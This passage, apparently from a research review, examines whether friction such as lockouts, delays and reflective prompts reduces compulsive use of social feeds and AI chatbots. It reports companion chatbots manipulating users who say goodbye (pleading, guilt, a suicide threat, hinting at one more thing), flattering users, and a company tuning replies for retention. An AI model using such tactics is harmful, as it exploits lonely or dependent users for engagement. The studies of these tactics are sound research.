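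*Before You Scroll Again* (2026) cites a systematic review that found strong lockouts more effective than notifications, though users often reported frustration with rigid restrictions. It also describes people abandoning self-tracking tools that did not adapt to their changing goals or circumstances. A lockout may work well only as long as people put up with it. If so, a trial that measures only the people who keep using the tool will overstate the benefit of strict friction.

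A system called InteractOut makes gestures such as taps and swipes slightly harder to perform. Meinhardt and colleagues cite it as evidence that subtle obstacles can reduce smartphone use, but in their own study, people with low self-control stopped scrolling sooner with a pop-up than with a gradual vibration. For people with high self-control, the two worked about equally well.

The self-control finding held when the researchers included people who had not experienced all three interruptions. A related finding, that impulsive people rated the pop-up more highly than the visual obstruction, became weaker. The self-control finding is therefore the better reason to think that gentle friction fails those who struggle most. But people already knew the pop-up from their own apps, and seven days was too short to show whether its advantage would shrink as they got used to the newer designs.

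The best choice may therefore differ from person to person. Meinhardt and colleagues cite a workplace study of software that blocked distractions, in which people with little self-control found it easier to concentrate, while those with plenty found the software stressful. They want audits of platforms to report results separately for these groups, and they criticise European guidelines on protecting minors for treating a tool as effective if it deters young people from spending more time on a platform. A tool could meet that criterion without helping the people who needed it.

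### Whether people who use less are better off

Deactivation experiments, in which randomly chosen people give up a product for a set time, most directly test how using it less affects well-being. The 2026 brief reports two such experiments. In the first, four weeks without Facebook raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. In the second, an additional five weeks without either Facebook or Instagram raised a related index by about 0.05 standard deviations.

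The average gains from quitting are small. A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores are spread, and a gain of 0.09 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile. A gain of 0.05 would move them to about the 52nd. These gains are not negligible for such a simple step. According to the brief, 0.09 is 25 to 40 percent of the effect of psychological interventions such as self-help or individual therapy.

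Partial reductions seem to have similar effects. In the 2020 experiment, people paid to cut down also gained 0.09 standard deviations, while those with limits gained 0.04, which could easily be chance. The improvements came mostly from better concentration and less distraction. Neither group showed a significant change in happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety.

Someone can wish they used Instagram less and still be better off with it than without it. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost each person about $4.62 over three weeks, while a single social media platform may be worth $50 billion or more a year to its American users.

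Addiction measures improved more consistently than well-being. Both the payments and the limits lowered scores on smartphone addiction questionnaires by 0.08 to 0.16 standard deviations. People reported losing less sleep to their phones, using them less mindlessly and finding them easier to put down. The effects were more positive for people who had scored higher on addiction at the start or had wanted to cut down.

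But these questionnaires cover several different things. An item such as using the phone "longer than intended" will tend to improve when people spend less time on it. Feeling anxious without the phone is closer to emotional dependence, and the researchers do not mention it among their examples of what improved. A limit could give people more control over their use without reducing their need for the product.

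*Effects of an intervention targeting social media app use on well‐being outcomes* reports the main results of a smaller randomised trial of Wellspent, an app that lets people set time limits for the social media apps they find most troublesome and shows a full-screen suggestion to stop when they reach one. Compared with a control group, people with Wellspent spent less time on their most problematic apps and improved on a measure of problematic *smartphone* use. But they did not improve significantly on problematic use of the *social media apps* themselves, or in their confidence that they could control it.

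The trial had only 70 participants and lasted three weeks, so it could have missed a modest improvement. Changes in well-being did not differ significantly between the two groups either, although people who began with more problematic smartphone use saw a larger reduction in stress. The app reduced the minutes people spent on the apps that bothered them, which is what a platform would normally measure, but it did not clearly change their relationship with those apps.

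## What keeps people talking to a chatbot, and how that differs from scrolling

In the experiments on feeds and app openings, friction interrupted acts that take almost no thought, such as swiping or tapping an icon. Continuing a conversation takes more thought, because nothing new appears until the user writes something. Writing each message already involves roughly the kind of deliberation that a reflective gate is meant to prompt. If people mostly stay in a chat through deliberate acts, a gate between messages would have little automatic behaviour to interrupt.

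The table compares a feed and a conversation at five points where a designer could add friction.

| Point | In a feed | In a conversation | Automatic or intended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the product | User taps an icon; new posts appear | User taps an icon; the last exchange or an empty box appears | Feed: often automatic. Chat: either |
| Taking the next step | User swipes; another post loads | User writes; the model replies to what she wrote | Feed: mostly automatic. Chat: mostly intended |
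| Reaching a stopping place | User keeps swiping; the feed never runs out | User finishes reading a reply, which often invites another message | Feed: people drift past it. Chat: people choose each message, but not always the total |
| Leaving | User closes the app; nothing answers | User closes the app or says goodbye; the model may reply with a reason to stay | Intended in both |
| Being drawn back | User responds to news of other people's activity | User returns to a character that has stored their history | Feed: often automatic. Chat: habit, need or both |

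### Opening the app

Chatbots and scrolling apps are most alike in how people open them. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) at the University of British Columbia (UBC) collected 334 Reddit posts and comments in which people described their own addictive use of chatbots. One person described repeatedly trying to take up old hobbies but picking up the phone and opening the chatbot apps again, and had deleted and reinstalled the app many times. This sounds like the habitual tap that one sec intercepts, and a delay before the app opens might well reduce it.

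Many other visits have a purpose. Drexel University's *Teens Are Becoming Concerned About Their Attachment to AI Chatbots* describes teenagers who turned to a chatbot when they were stressed or lonely. A girl who opens a companion app after a row with her mother knows why. A slow breath might calm her a little, but she would probably still want to talk.

Notifications can prompt people to open either a feed or a chatbot. *Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces* (2024), a review of earlier research, describes persistent notifications from social agents as nagging that forces users into "social situations". A companion's notification reads like a message from someone waiting for an answer, which may be harder to ignore than a feed's notification, which usually reports what other people have done.

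### Writing the next message

A user moves through a feed by swiping, but in a chat she reads the reply, decides what she thinks of it and puts an answer into words. Ruiz and colleagues had to add buttons to make people respond to each post, whereas a chat doesn't continue without a response.

Chat users can mean to write every message and still not control how long they stay. Someone may find himself writing at three in the morning without ever having meant to. Normative dissociation can set in during demanding activities too. A pause in a feed gives people a chance to notice that they are scrolling, but chat users already know that they are writing to a chatbot and may instead have lost track of the time. A reminder about the whole session could give them new information, while a gate before each message mostly could not.

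This contrast has limits. Chatbots reply at once, and a message as short as "go on" takes little more deliberation than a swipe. The 2024 review lists seamless interfaces among its harmful patterns because they make effortless, impulsive use easier. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites research showing that people process digital content quickly and by rules of thumb, even when they could think more carefully.

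Of the things people do with a chatbot, rerolling is the most like scrolling. Many chatbots have a button that replaces the latest reply with a new one, so the user gets unpredictable text without writing anything. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) treats a press as a sign that the reply was unsatisfactory. That is surely true of some presses, but users also press the button when they like the reply and hope for an even better one, and a count of presses can't distinguish the two reasons.

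So the opposing view is right about some acts, such as rerolling and habitual checking, which can be as automatic as anything in a feed. A short delay on the reroll button would resemble the feed experiments more closely than a delay before every reply would. The opposing view is much less convincing for someone who spends several minutes composing a message about her divorce.

### A conversation that can always continue

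Like a scrolling feed, a chat has no built-in ending. The user could stop after any reply, but she can always ask for more, and AI companions often give her a reason to.

Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. Most also shared excerpts from their chats. The companions coaxed users to keep talking, claimed to need their care and escalated the relationship. When one user suggested ending the relationship, the companion's reply included a suicide threat. The researchers recruited partly by contacting people who had posted publicly about their experiences, so the study shows that companions produce such messages but is weak evidence of how often they do.

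Role play extends a conversation without any pressure from the character, because the user can always write another scene, change the plot or start again with a different version of the same character. Shen and colleagues call the wider appeal of chatbots the "AI Genie" phenomenon, meaning that people can get exactly what they want with minimal effort. Some users kept several chats going at once. The researchers did not find the usual form of tolerance, in which people need more and more time to get the same effect. They saw more clearly that use broadened, as people opened more threads or brought the chatbot more kinds of problem. A limit on the length of one conversation would do little to curb this broader use.

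When a chatbot agrees with people, sending the next message becomes more rewarding. In 13 of the Reddit entries, people linked their use to the chatbot's agreeableness. One of them had low self-esteem and enjoyed the constant compliments. A feed can show people opinions they share, but it doesn't praise what they have just written.

Romantic exchanges also tend to precede long conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined chat logs from a group that included some very heavy users. After a message expressing romantic interest, conversations continued for more than twice as many messages as after one without it, even after accounting for how far into the conversation the message came. The study could not establish that romance lengthened the chats, because people who planned to chat for longer may also have been more likely to flirt.

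### What happens when people say goodbye

Some chatbot users say goodbye before they leave, unlike people scrolling Instagram, who close the feed with one gesture. The goodbye gives the chatbot a chance to respond after the user has decided to leave.

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked how often users say goodbye before leaving. Users did so in 11.5 to 23.2 percent of conversations across three sets of chat records, and in more than half of the conversations with the most messages. So the people most involved with a chatbot are the most likely to say goodbye.

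The researchers then audited six companion apps. They had a language model play the user, exchange four messages with a companion and say goodbye. They repeated this 200 times per app, and two of the researchers judged whether each reply to the goodbye was manipulative. The share of manipulative replies was 59 percent for PolyBuzz, 57 for Talkie, 31 for Replika, 26.5 for Character.ai and 13.5 for Chai, an average of 37.4 percent across the five. The sixth app, Flourish, is a wellness product run by a public benefit corporation, and none of its 200 replies was manipulative. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon.

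To test whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion answered with an ordinary goodbye or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. People could then end the chat or continue for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the farewell | Average messages afterwards | Average seconds afterwards |
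|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
| Claims to need the user | 0.93 | 42 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 |
| Presses for an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| Hints at one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 |

The paper summarises the largest effect as up to 14 times more engagement, though dividing the two average message counts gives nearly 16. This amounted to about three extra messages and an extra minute and a half. That is small for one evening, but a user who says goodbye every night would encounter it often.

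Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages and words after each of the five manipulative replies, but it did not explain the extra time. This pattern fits short, irritated answers. Guilt and enjoyment explained neither. In 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, 75 percent of users repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43 percent answered politely.

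The result for guilt may not carry over to real companions, since these people had talked to the chatbot for only fifteen minutes. A user who has talked to the same character for a year could easily feel guilty. The hint worked without that history, and in a second experiment with 1,160 people it was as effective after five minutes of chat as after fifteen. According to the HBS AI Institute's (2026) announcement of a talk by De Freitas, curiosity does less to keep people chatting when they see the reply as manipulative.

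These replies are a form of design friction that makes it harder to leave. So is the message that Character.AI shows people who try to delete their accounts, which warns that they will lose "the love that we shared". Adding a prompt to pause and reflect would make little sense here, because the user has already reflected and decided to go. It would be more direct to remove the obstacle by changing what the chatbot says.

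The anger result also suggests a risk in adding friction to chat products. If a companion itself tells users to take a break, some who resent the message may stay to argue with it, which they can't do with a pop-up on Instagram. This is only a guess, because the experiment tested attempts to keep people in the conversation, not attempts to get them to leave.

People who received the hint sent messages averaging fewer than five words, often just asking what the companion wanted to say. This also gives some support to the view that messages can be nearly automatic.

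### Why people come back to the same chatbot

Notifications and habit can bring people back to a social media feed or a chatbot. A chatbot may also have stored what they told it, which gives them a reason to return to that chatbot in particular.

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts that a classifier had judged likely to come from teenagers. It attributes the sense of a mutual relationship with a chatbot to three features: the replies respond to what the user has just written, memory connects the replies to earlier conversations, and the chatbot seems to have a consistent personality.

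*Self-disclosure*, which means telling someone private things about oneself, probably strengthens the attachment in stages:

1. Telling a chatbot something embarrassing feels less risky than telling a person, so the user says more.
2. The reply takes up what she said, which feels like attention.
3. The product stores some of it and uses it in later replies, so she feels known.
4. Confiding again becomes easier, while starting over elsewhere would mean explaining everything from the beginning.

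The first three stages draw on research the paper reviews, and the last is an inference from them. A video feed also adapts to its user, but mostly based on what she watches. She hasn't confided in it, so she loses less by leaving.

This could explain why some people react to a forgotten detail or an outage as though something had gone wrong between friends. It also limits what friction can do, because a ten-second wait doesn't make a companion's knowledge of someone's childhood less valuable to that person. Knowing that the companion is artificial doesn't help much either, since the posts described guilt, grief and distress in people who were well aware of it.

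*How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), a longitudinal study, found that people could become attached to and dependent on even general-purpose companions with few human-like features. Reliance grew with longer use, but people who are becoming lonelier may also use a companion for longer, so longer use alone may not explain the increase.

### What people who want to stop describe

Shen and colleagues sorted their Reddit entries into three types of addiction. *Escapist roleplay* (125 cases) means immersion in fictional worlds. *Pseudosocial companion* (86) means attachment to a chatbot as if it were a real person. *Epistemic rabbit hole* (13) means compulsive questioning that crowds out other things. They left the other 110 entries unclassified. Research on chatbot dependence has concentrated on companionship, but the large number of role-play cases is a reason to study role-play too.

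Of the 197 entries that mentioned symptoms, 55 percent described chatbot use dominating the person's thoughts or behaviour, 32 percent described conflict with other activities, 23 percent relapse, and 19 percent distress when they could not use the chatbot. An entry could count towards more than one symptom. Some researchers doubt that chatbot addiction is a useful concept because they see too little evidence of impaired functioning. These accounts are some evidence that serious impairment occurs, but they are self-reported and include no clinical assessment.

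The types also differed in what people said had helped them. Thirteen people found it helpful to try to break the habit, often by deleting an app or account, and 15 did not. For role-play users, alternatives such as writing stories or taking up hobbies helped in 18 of 19 cases. Seeking out real relationships helped all four companion users who reported on it and none of the three role-play users. These numbers are too small to establish which remedy works, but it makes sense that people do better when they replace what the chatbot gave them.

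Researchers at Drexel University analysed 318 posts about Character.AI by users who said they were 13 to 17, and found in them all six features of the addiction framework described earlier. Some teenagers quit and came back days or weeks later. About a quarter of the posts mentioned using the chatbot for emotional or psychological support, and just over 5 percent mentioned creativity or entertainment. Matt Namvarpour, the study's first author, said leaving can feel like "distancing from something meaningful" as well as stopping a habit.

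In a much larger study, *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract 8,207 interactions from 248,830 posts in seven Reddit communities. They grouped the interactions into ten roles that the companion played. Friends made up 36 percent of the interactions, romantic partners 31 percent and coaches 13 percent. Signs of disruption to daily life appeared in 25 percent of interactions with coaches, 19 percent with guardians and 17 percent with friends. Romantic partners were more often associated with changes in mood (38 percent) and strong attachment (15 percent).

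If the result for coaches is real, rules aimed only at romantic companions would miss a good deal of harm. But the language model inferred signs of addiction from short accounts, and it applied the labels loosely. In one example, a person was "completely distracted at work" after sending a companion a picture of a burrito. Agarwal and colleagues count this as two signs of addiction, although a single episode of distraction is weak evidence of one. Human annotators checked a sample and found the model's labels for addiction signs 80 percent accurate.

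None of these studies can show how common dependence is, because people chose whether to post. Shen and colleagues kept only posts by people who reported an addiction, so their sample has no contented users for comparison. A forum for people with AI partners may attract mostly happy users, while a forum for quitting will attract unhappy ones. Agarwal and colleagues drew 62 percent of their posts from a single Replika community and used only the more popular posts from the Character.AI one. Teenagers' ages were self-declared or estimated from their writing. The Drexel researchers and Agarwal and colleagues also used the same Character.AI forum, so their findings do not fully confirm one another. The posts do describe in detail how people come to find it hard to stop, which usage records would not reveal.

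### Why companies prefer longer conversations

At least one company has published direct evidence of tuning a companion for retention. Irvine and colleagues worked at Chai Research, which runs the Chai app, or collaborated with it. They trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict which replies would keep people talking. One way they labelled past replies was:

y = 1 if the user sent at least K more messages after the reply, and y = 0 otherwise

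With K set to 1, any reply that the user answered counted as engaging. From these labels the reward model learned to estimate

R(r) = the probability that y = 1 for reply r, given the conversation so far

When a user wrote something, the chatbot generated several replies (four in the early tests), and the app sent the one with the highest R. This changed which replies people saw without retraining the chatbot.

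In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, the method increased messages per conversation by up to 70 percent and 30-day retention by more than 30 percent, compared with the same chatbot without it. The underlying model was small even for 2023, and people may have stayed because the replies were better. The study did not measure dependence, but this kind of training does not distinguish enjoyable replies from ones that make it hard to leave. The hint about one more thing would have scored very well because users reply to it.

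Oddly, Chai had the lowest share of manipulative farewells among the five apps in the audit that used them. The studies were two years apart, so the app may have changed. Still, a company can tune a chatbot for retention without manipulative farewells, and banning them would not prevent that.

Companion apps earn money from advertisements, subscriptions and in-app purchases. De Freitas and colleagues point out that all three bring in more when people stay engaged, so a company that added effective friction would expect to lose revenue. Researchers at the Center for Democracy and Technology argue in 404 Media's *new study reveals the manipulative dark patterns of ai chatbots* that the incentives behind manipulative design on social media have carried over to chatbots. The incentive is less clear for general assistants, because the company pays for the computing behind each reply and a subscriber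 who writes less pays the same fee.

Companies also have some commercial reason for restraint. In another experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, people who read about a companion that pleaded or grabbed the user's arm were more inclined to stop using the app and to warn others about it. Hinting at one more thing did not have this effect. Market pressure might eliminate the crudest tactics but leave the most effective one in place.

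### Which kinds of use friction should reach

If this account of chatbots is right, friction should work best on the acts that most resemble scrolling. A delay before the chatbot opens should reduce habitual checking, and a pause on the reroll button should reduce rerolling. The effects might be about as large as one sec's if people choose the delay themselves.

Long role-play sessions are harder to curb. A delay before each reply would probably annoy users without getting them to stop, because they want to know what happens next in the story. An interruption after an hour could help someone who had meant to stop, especially if it came with a suggestion of something else to do. As with time limits on phones, some users would switch to another character or app, so a trial should count use across all of them.

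Delays might reduce compulsive questioning, because users describe instant answers as part of the attraction. This prediction is weak because it rests on only 13 cases. Reducing use may not be the goal, since *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes frictions meant to change how people used a chatbot's help without discouraging use.

Friction should do least for people who are attached to a particular companion or rely on it for comfort. They know what they are doing and why, and a pause doesn't change the reason. A trial could test this by randomly assigning some attached users to a delay and asking all of them some weeks later how they feel when the companion is unavailable. If those with the delay were clearly less distressed, the prediction would be wrong, and habit would have to play a larger part in attachment than users' own accounts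 suggest.

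## Friction added to each exchange with a chatbot

Several experiments have added friction between a user's message and a chatbot's reply, but the participants were writing, coding or making choices, not looking for company. Helen Weixu Chen and Katy Gero made the widest comparison in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, testing six types of friction on the same group of people.

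Chen and Gero wanted friction to keep people involved in their work, not to make them use a chatbot less. They were concerned that a short request produces usable text so easily that the user hardly has to think. They considered withholding each reply for a long time, an idea they took from a focus app, but decided that a long lockout was out of proportion to a quick exchange and might feel like a punishment. Their study therefore left out long lockouts, the obstacle that seems most likely to make people stop.

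### Six ways to obstruct a reply

Chen and Gero collected 73 friction designs from 24 recent papers and found that most worked in one of three ways. Some *elicit a contribution* by requiring the user to supply extra information, reasoning or effort. Some *restrict access* by delaying or blocking something the user would normally get at once. Others *reshape output* by changing the length, form or purpose of what the system shows. A design can do two of these things. For example, Chen and Gero counted the compulsory reactions that Ruiz and colleagues put in a feed as both a contribution and a restriction.

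They then built two chatbot interfaces for each mechanism:

| Mechanism | Interface | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Eliciting a contribution | Think Multiplier | The user must write at least 20 words, and the reply is at most about half as long as the prompt |
| Eliciting a contribution | User Echo | The user sends a request, then drafts an answer to it; the model comments on the draft and adds ideas |
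| Restricting access | Hold Reveal | The reply stays blurred unless the user holds down the 1, 2, 9 and 0 keys together, which takes both hands |
| Restricting access | Timer Lockout | The user slides a control to see the reply for 15 seconds, after which it locks again; copying is impossible |
| Reshaping output | Less is More | The model replies with a single sentence |
| Reshaping output | Elenchus | The model replies only with questions that challenge the user's thinking, as Socrates did |

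### Slower writing that people remembered better

Twenty-four adults used all six interfaces, as well as an ordinary version of ChatGPT and a text box with no AI, in an order that varied by person. With each, they wrote 50 to 80 words on a topic such as nuclear power or universal basic income. They rated the workload and how far the writing felt like their own. After an interview and 50 simple sums meant to clear their short-term memory, they tried to reproduce what they had written.

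The table adds the ChatGPT average to each difference that Chen and Gero reported. Extra workload is the increase over ChatGPT in the average of five ratings, including effort and frustration.

| Condition | Extra workload | Ownership (1 to 5) | Recall (0 to 1) | Turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | – | 2.00 | 0.38 | 2.13 |
| Think Multiplier | 5.73 | 3.92 | 0.61 | 3.38 |
| User Echo | 2.13 | 3.04 | 0.45 | 3.46 |
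| Hold Reveal | 4.55 | 3.00 | 0.61 | No increase |
| Timer Lockout | 5.65 | 3.21 | 0.67 | No increase |
| Less is More | 4.56 | 3.38 | 0.59 | 6.04 |
| Elenchus | 5.59 | 4.25 | 0.78 | 3.42 |
| No AI | 3.44 | 4.71 | 0.88 | – |

All six obstacles significantly increased workload and ownership, and all but User Echo significantly improved recall. People finished in 3.15 minutes on average with ChatGPT and in about four and a half without any AI. They took longer with every obstacle, averaging about 6.6 minutes with Think Multiplier, 6.1 with Elenchus and a little over five with each of the others.

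In a separate recognition test, people had to pick out a sentence they had written from four options. About 15 of the 24 recognized theirs when they had written with ChatGPT, compared with 23 for Elenchus and all 24 for Less is More. No other interface produced a significant improvement. Chen and Gero point out that Elenchus and Less is More did the most to stop the model from supplying a paragraph that people could adopt as it was.

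Extra time could have explained the better memory in the feed experiment. Here, User Echo and Timer Lockout took about the same time, yet recall was 0.45 with User Echo and 0.67 with Timer Lockout, so extra time can't be the whole explanation. With User Echo, people could still take the model's finished prose after writing their own draft. But the researchers did not test the difference in recall directly, and a sample of 24 people who each wrote one short text per interface is too small to settle it.

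An obstacle's usefulness also depended on what the person wanted. One participant liked the questions from Elenchus because they suggested directions for their thinking. Another, who had already chosen an argument and wanted facts to support it, found the questions frustrating. When asked to design their own chatbot, many participants described one that could switch between asking questions and helping directly.

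### When friction adds messages

People sent nearly three times as many messages with Less is More as with ChatGPT. They still got their paragraph, but it took six exchanges instead of two. One participant asked in turn for a thesis statement, the first claim, an explanation of that claim, evidence and examples.

A cap on the length of replies could backfire in a companion product, because a user who wants the rest of a scene can ask for it one sentence at a time. A company that measures engagement by counting messages, as Chai did when it tuned its companion, would count those extra requests as higher engagement. Only the two interfaces that hid the reply avoided adding exchanges. People using them asked for shorter answers or did without, and one said of Timer Lockout, "I just wrote it myself."

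The second warning is that participants found ways around Think Multiplier's 20-word minimum. The interface was supposed to reject padding, but one participant added strings of single letters to ordinary requests, and another kept pasting in the model's earlier replies. Both were volunteers in an hour-long study with little at stake. Someone who badly wants to hear from a companion has more reason to look for a workaround and more time to find one.

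### Friction against wrong answers

Friction has been studied for longer in research on AI advice. A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that makes people think at the moment of a decision, such as a checklist or a pause before a doctor settles on a diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) used such steps to try to reduce *overreliance*, or following an AI's advice even when it is wrong.

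In one experiment, participants looked at photographs of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions and was wrong a quarter of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to click to see them, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds. The analysis covered 199 people, including some who worked without AI.

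When the AI was wrong about which ingredient to remove, people followed it in 64 percent of choices if they saw the explanation immediately and in 48 percent if there was a forcing step. For the complete decision, which included choosing a replacement, the rate fell from 30 percent to 26 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The forcing step also only partly offset the loss of accuracy caused by the wrong advice. On the same questions, people chose the right ingredient 49 percent of the time without AI, 27 percent with a forcing step, and 8 percent with only the explanation.

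The three forcing steps did not differ significantly from one another, so having to decide first was not detectably better than just waiting. People tended to resist wrong advice better with the designs they liked and trusted less. Those who enjoy effortful thinking gained more from forcing than those who don't, which is a problem if the second group needs more help.

Newer studies suggest that more thinking may not give more protection. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan for a piece of writing before judging the draft. Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to mental load. Participants found "what if" questions more helpful, but these reduced overreliance less. Asking both kinds together may have been useless or even harmful.

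*AI Watchdog* describes a test in live conversations, which are closer to companion use than a single decision is. Its 150 participants used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation. The chatbot was scripted to manipulate them at ten points, for example by flattering them or favouring a worse hotel. In one group, when a classifier detected manipulation, a cartoon dog barked and showed a question that people could dismiss. Another group had to write the dog a reply before continuing. Two more groups got a briefing beforehand, and a control group got nothing.

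People in the control group followed the manipulative suggestions 71.7 percent of the time. The dismissible warning cut this to 53.7 percent. With the compulsory reply, the rate was 63.0 percent, which did not differ significantly from either of the other rates. The experiment had only 30 people per group, too few to establish that the compulsory reply was worse, but there was no sign that compulsion helped. Each person in the two warning groups saw about 13 warnings, some of them false alarms, over 28 replies, so having to write an answer every time must have become tedious.

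The dismissible warning also worked without making people noticeably more aware of manipulation. People who saw it reported no more manipulation afterwards than the control group did, and 80 percent of all participants never flagged a message. This is some evidence against the idea that friction must make people consciously reflect before it can change their behavior.

### Longer prompts and explained code

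Another kind of friction makes laziness cost time. *Psychological ownership* is the feeling that a piece of work belongs to you, and *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help* (2024) introduced a submit button that people had to hold down for longer if their prompt was short. Joshi and Vogel (2025), in *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, then tested it on people who were asking an AI for short stories. For prompts of up to 150 words, the rule was:

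holding time in seconds = 60 × (1 − words ÷ 150)

A 15-word prompt therefore led to a 54-second delay, while a 150-word prompt led to none. In a second version, people instead had to move a slider up and down as many as 225 times.

The median prompt among 29 people was 15 words with an ordinary button, 35 with the holding rule and 49 with the slider. Their sense of ownership rose from 28 out of 100 to 41 and 48, and frustration also rose, from almost zero. Because everyone used the ordinary button first, practice may explain some of the difference. With the holding rule, 16 of the 29 submitted a prompt exactly as long as the one they had when they first pressed the button, and most of those 16 just held the button for the required time.

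Joshi and Vogel then recruited 30 new people and added AI-generated questions, which appeared whenever someone stopped typing and suggested details to include. The median prompt was 155 words with the holding rule and 150.5 with the slider, compared with 19 with an ordinary button and the same kind of questions. Adding either obstacle to the questions drew out about eight times as much text as the questions alone, which matters a good deal if the text is about the user's life.

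Programming teachers also worry that students paste in code they don't understand. Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code*, tested seven remedies on 82 students. In one, students had to answer questions about parts of the code before they could use it. In another, they had to work out each step before the AI revealed the next line. None of the seven significantly improved how well students later coded without AI.

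Revealing the code step by step looked the most promising, with an average score of 58 against 32 for students who got the code straight away. But each group had only about ten students, and the advantage disappeared when 42 others tried a refined version (55 against 58). Those students took nearly twice as long over the task, though their confidence matched their actual ability slightly better.

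### Relying on answers and depending on company

All this research concerns people who rely on a chatbot for answers or finished work. Emotional dependence could respond quite differently, mainly because a forcing step helps only when there is a mistake for the user to catch. Someone who thinks again about a meal may notice that the AI overlooked the rice, but a comforting reply doesn't contain that kind of mistake.

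Writing assistants and companions also differ in what people can turn to instead. Someone who gives up on a writing assistant with added friction can write the paragraph unaided, as several of Chen and Gero's participants did, and finish faster. The alternative to a companion's comfort is usually another person. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* was sad to be confiding in an AI because "it feels like I have no one else". Friction would make the chatbot less convenient for that person without giving them anyone else to talk to.

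The experiments also measured only overreliance, using agreement with bad advice, memory for a paragraph and scores on a coding task. These measures are sensible for that purpose, but they don't measure dependence like that of the teenager in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* who wrote of having "a panic attack after waking up and finding the site unavailable".

Effort could even strengthen attachment to a companion. Joshi and Vogel's ownership score included people's emotional connection to the story, and one participant who had to work the slider reported "a slightly deeper connection since I sort of had to work for it". A short story is very different from a relationship, so this is only a possibility. But a trial of friction in a companion product should check for it, since every obstacle in Chen and Gero's study also increased ownership.

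### A hypothetical question before the chat

Suppose a companion app made users type an answer to "What do you want from this chat?" before they could continue, either once when they opened the app or before every message. The experiments give some idea of what might happen.

The question in a reflective gate is meant to make people think about why they are opening the app, and it might prompt some to leave. The imaginary student from the start of the report might open his role-play bot, type "nothing really, I have a lecture at nine" and put the phone down. An earlier browser extension, included in Chen and Gero's collection, asked people why they were opening Facebook and kept their answer on the screen. Chen and Gero cite that research as evidence that such reminders can reduce distraction. The student's gate would probably work better with a button to close the app beside the text box,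 because in the online experiment on one sec's pause, the option to leave had a larger effect than the message.

The reflection step might instead become a ritual. Each evening, the widow from the same examples would type "to tell you about my day". By the second week, she would type it without reading the question, or enter a single letter. If the app asked before every message, she would probably start doing this on the first night. The company would record that she always completes the reflection step, but nothing else about her evening would have changed.

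The worst outcome is that the question invites further disclosure. A man whose marriage has just ended takes the question as interest from his companion. He starts the conversation by confiding the most painful thing on his mind, which is that he wants someone to tell him it wasn't his fault. The companion tells him so. Confiding in a chatbot tends to deepen attachment, and *From Reliance to Overreliance* describes people expressing dependency after they had disclosed their problems and received support. The long prompts in Joshi and Vogel's second experiment suggest that a well-placed question can draw out a lot.

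Small design choices would probably decide whether a prompt leads the user to leave or to keep talking. A plain screen that is clearly separate from the character, offers a way out and discards the user's answer should favour leaving. If the companion asks the same question in its own voice and remembers the answer, it would just invite more conversation. Asking when the app opens also seems better than asking at each exchange. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, young adults' accounts suggested that how often people turn to a chatbot, and how their behaviour changes over time, may indicate dependence better than session length.

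A more structured conversation about goals might not solve the problem either. *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (2026) found that guidance from a chatbot made people's goals more specific, but that people who used the more elaborate chatbots were less committed to their goals. Someone could make a precise plan to talk for twenty minutes but have little intention of following it.

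As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a test of this question, or of any other friction added to each exchange, with users of a companion product. The nearest attempt is probably SHIELD, a system that detects manipulative replies from companion chatbots and produces warnings. According to *AI Watchdog*, SHIELD's developers evaluated it on synthetic single-turn conversations, so they did not test how users respond to the warnings.

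Proposals are easier to find. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* suggests usage tracking, personal limits and emotional check-ins, although a check-in also invites users to confide in the chatbot. *The Agony of Opacity* (2025) adapts the advance directive, a document in which people record how they want others to treat them in a mental health crisis. A chatbot could ask users in advance how they usually socialise and who they are close to, then use the answers to nudge them towards those people. This would direct users to someone else, which a check-in question alone does not, but it too requires them to tell the product a lot about themselves.

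A trial of the opening question would need to record what people type as well as whether they leave. Answers that shrink to a word or two over several weeks would suggest that people are answering out of habit. If the answers grow longer and more personal, the company should probably remove the question, even if people are spending fewer minutes in the app.

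## Break reminders and time limits in chat products

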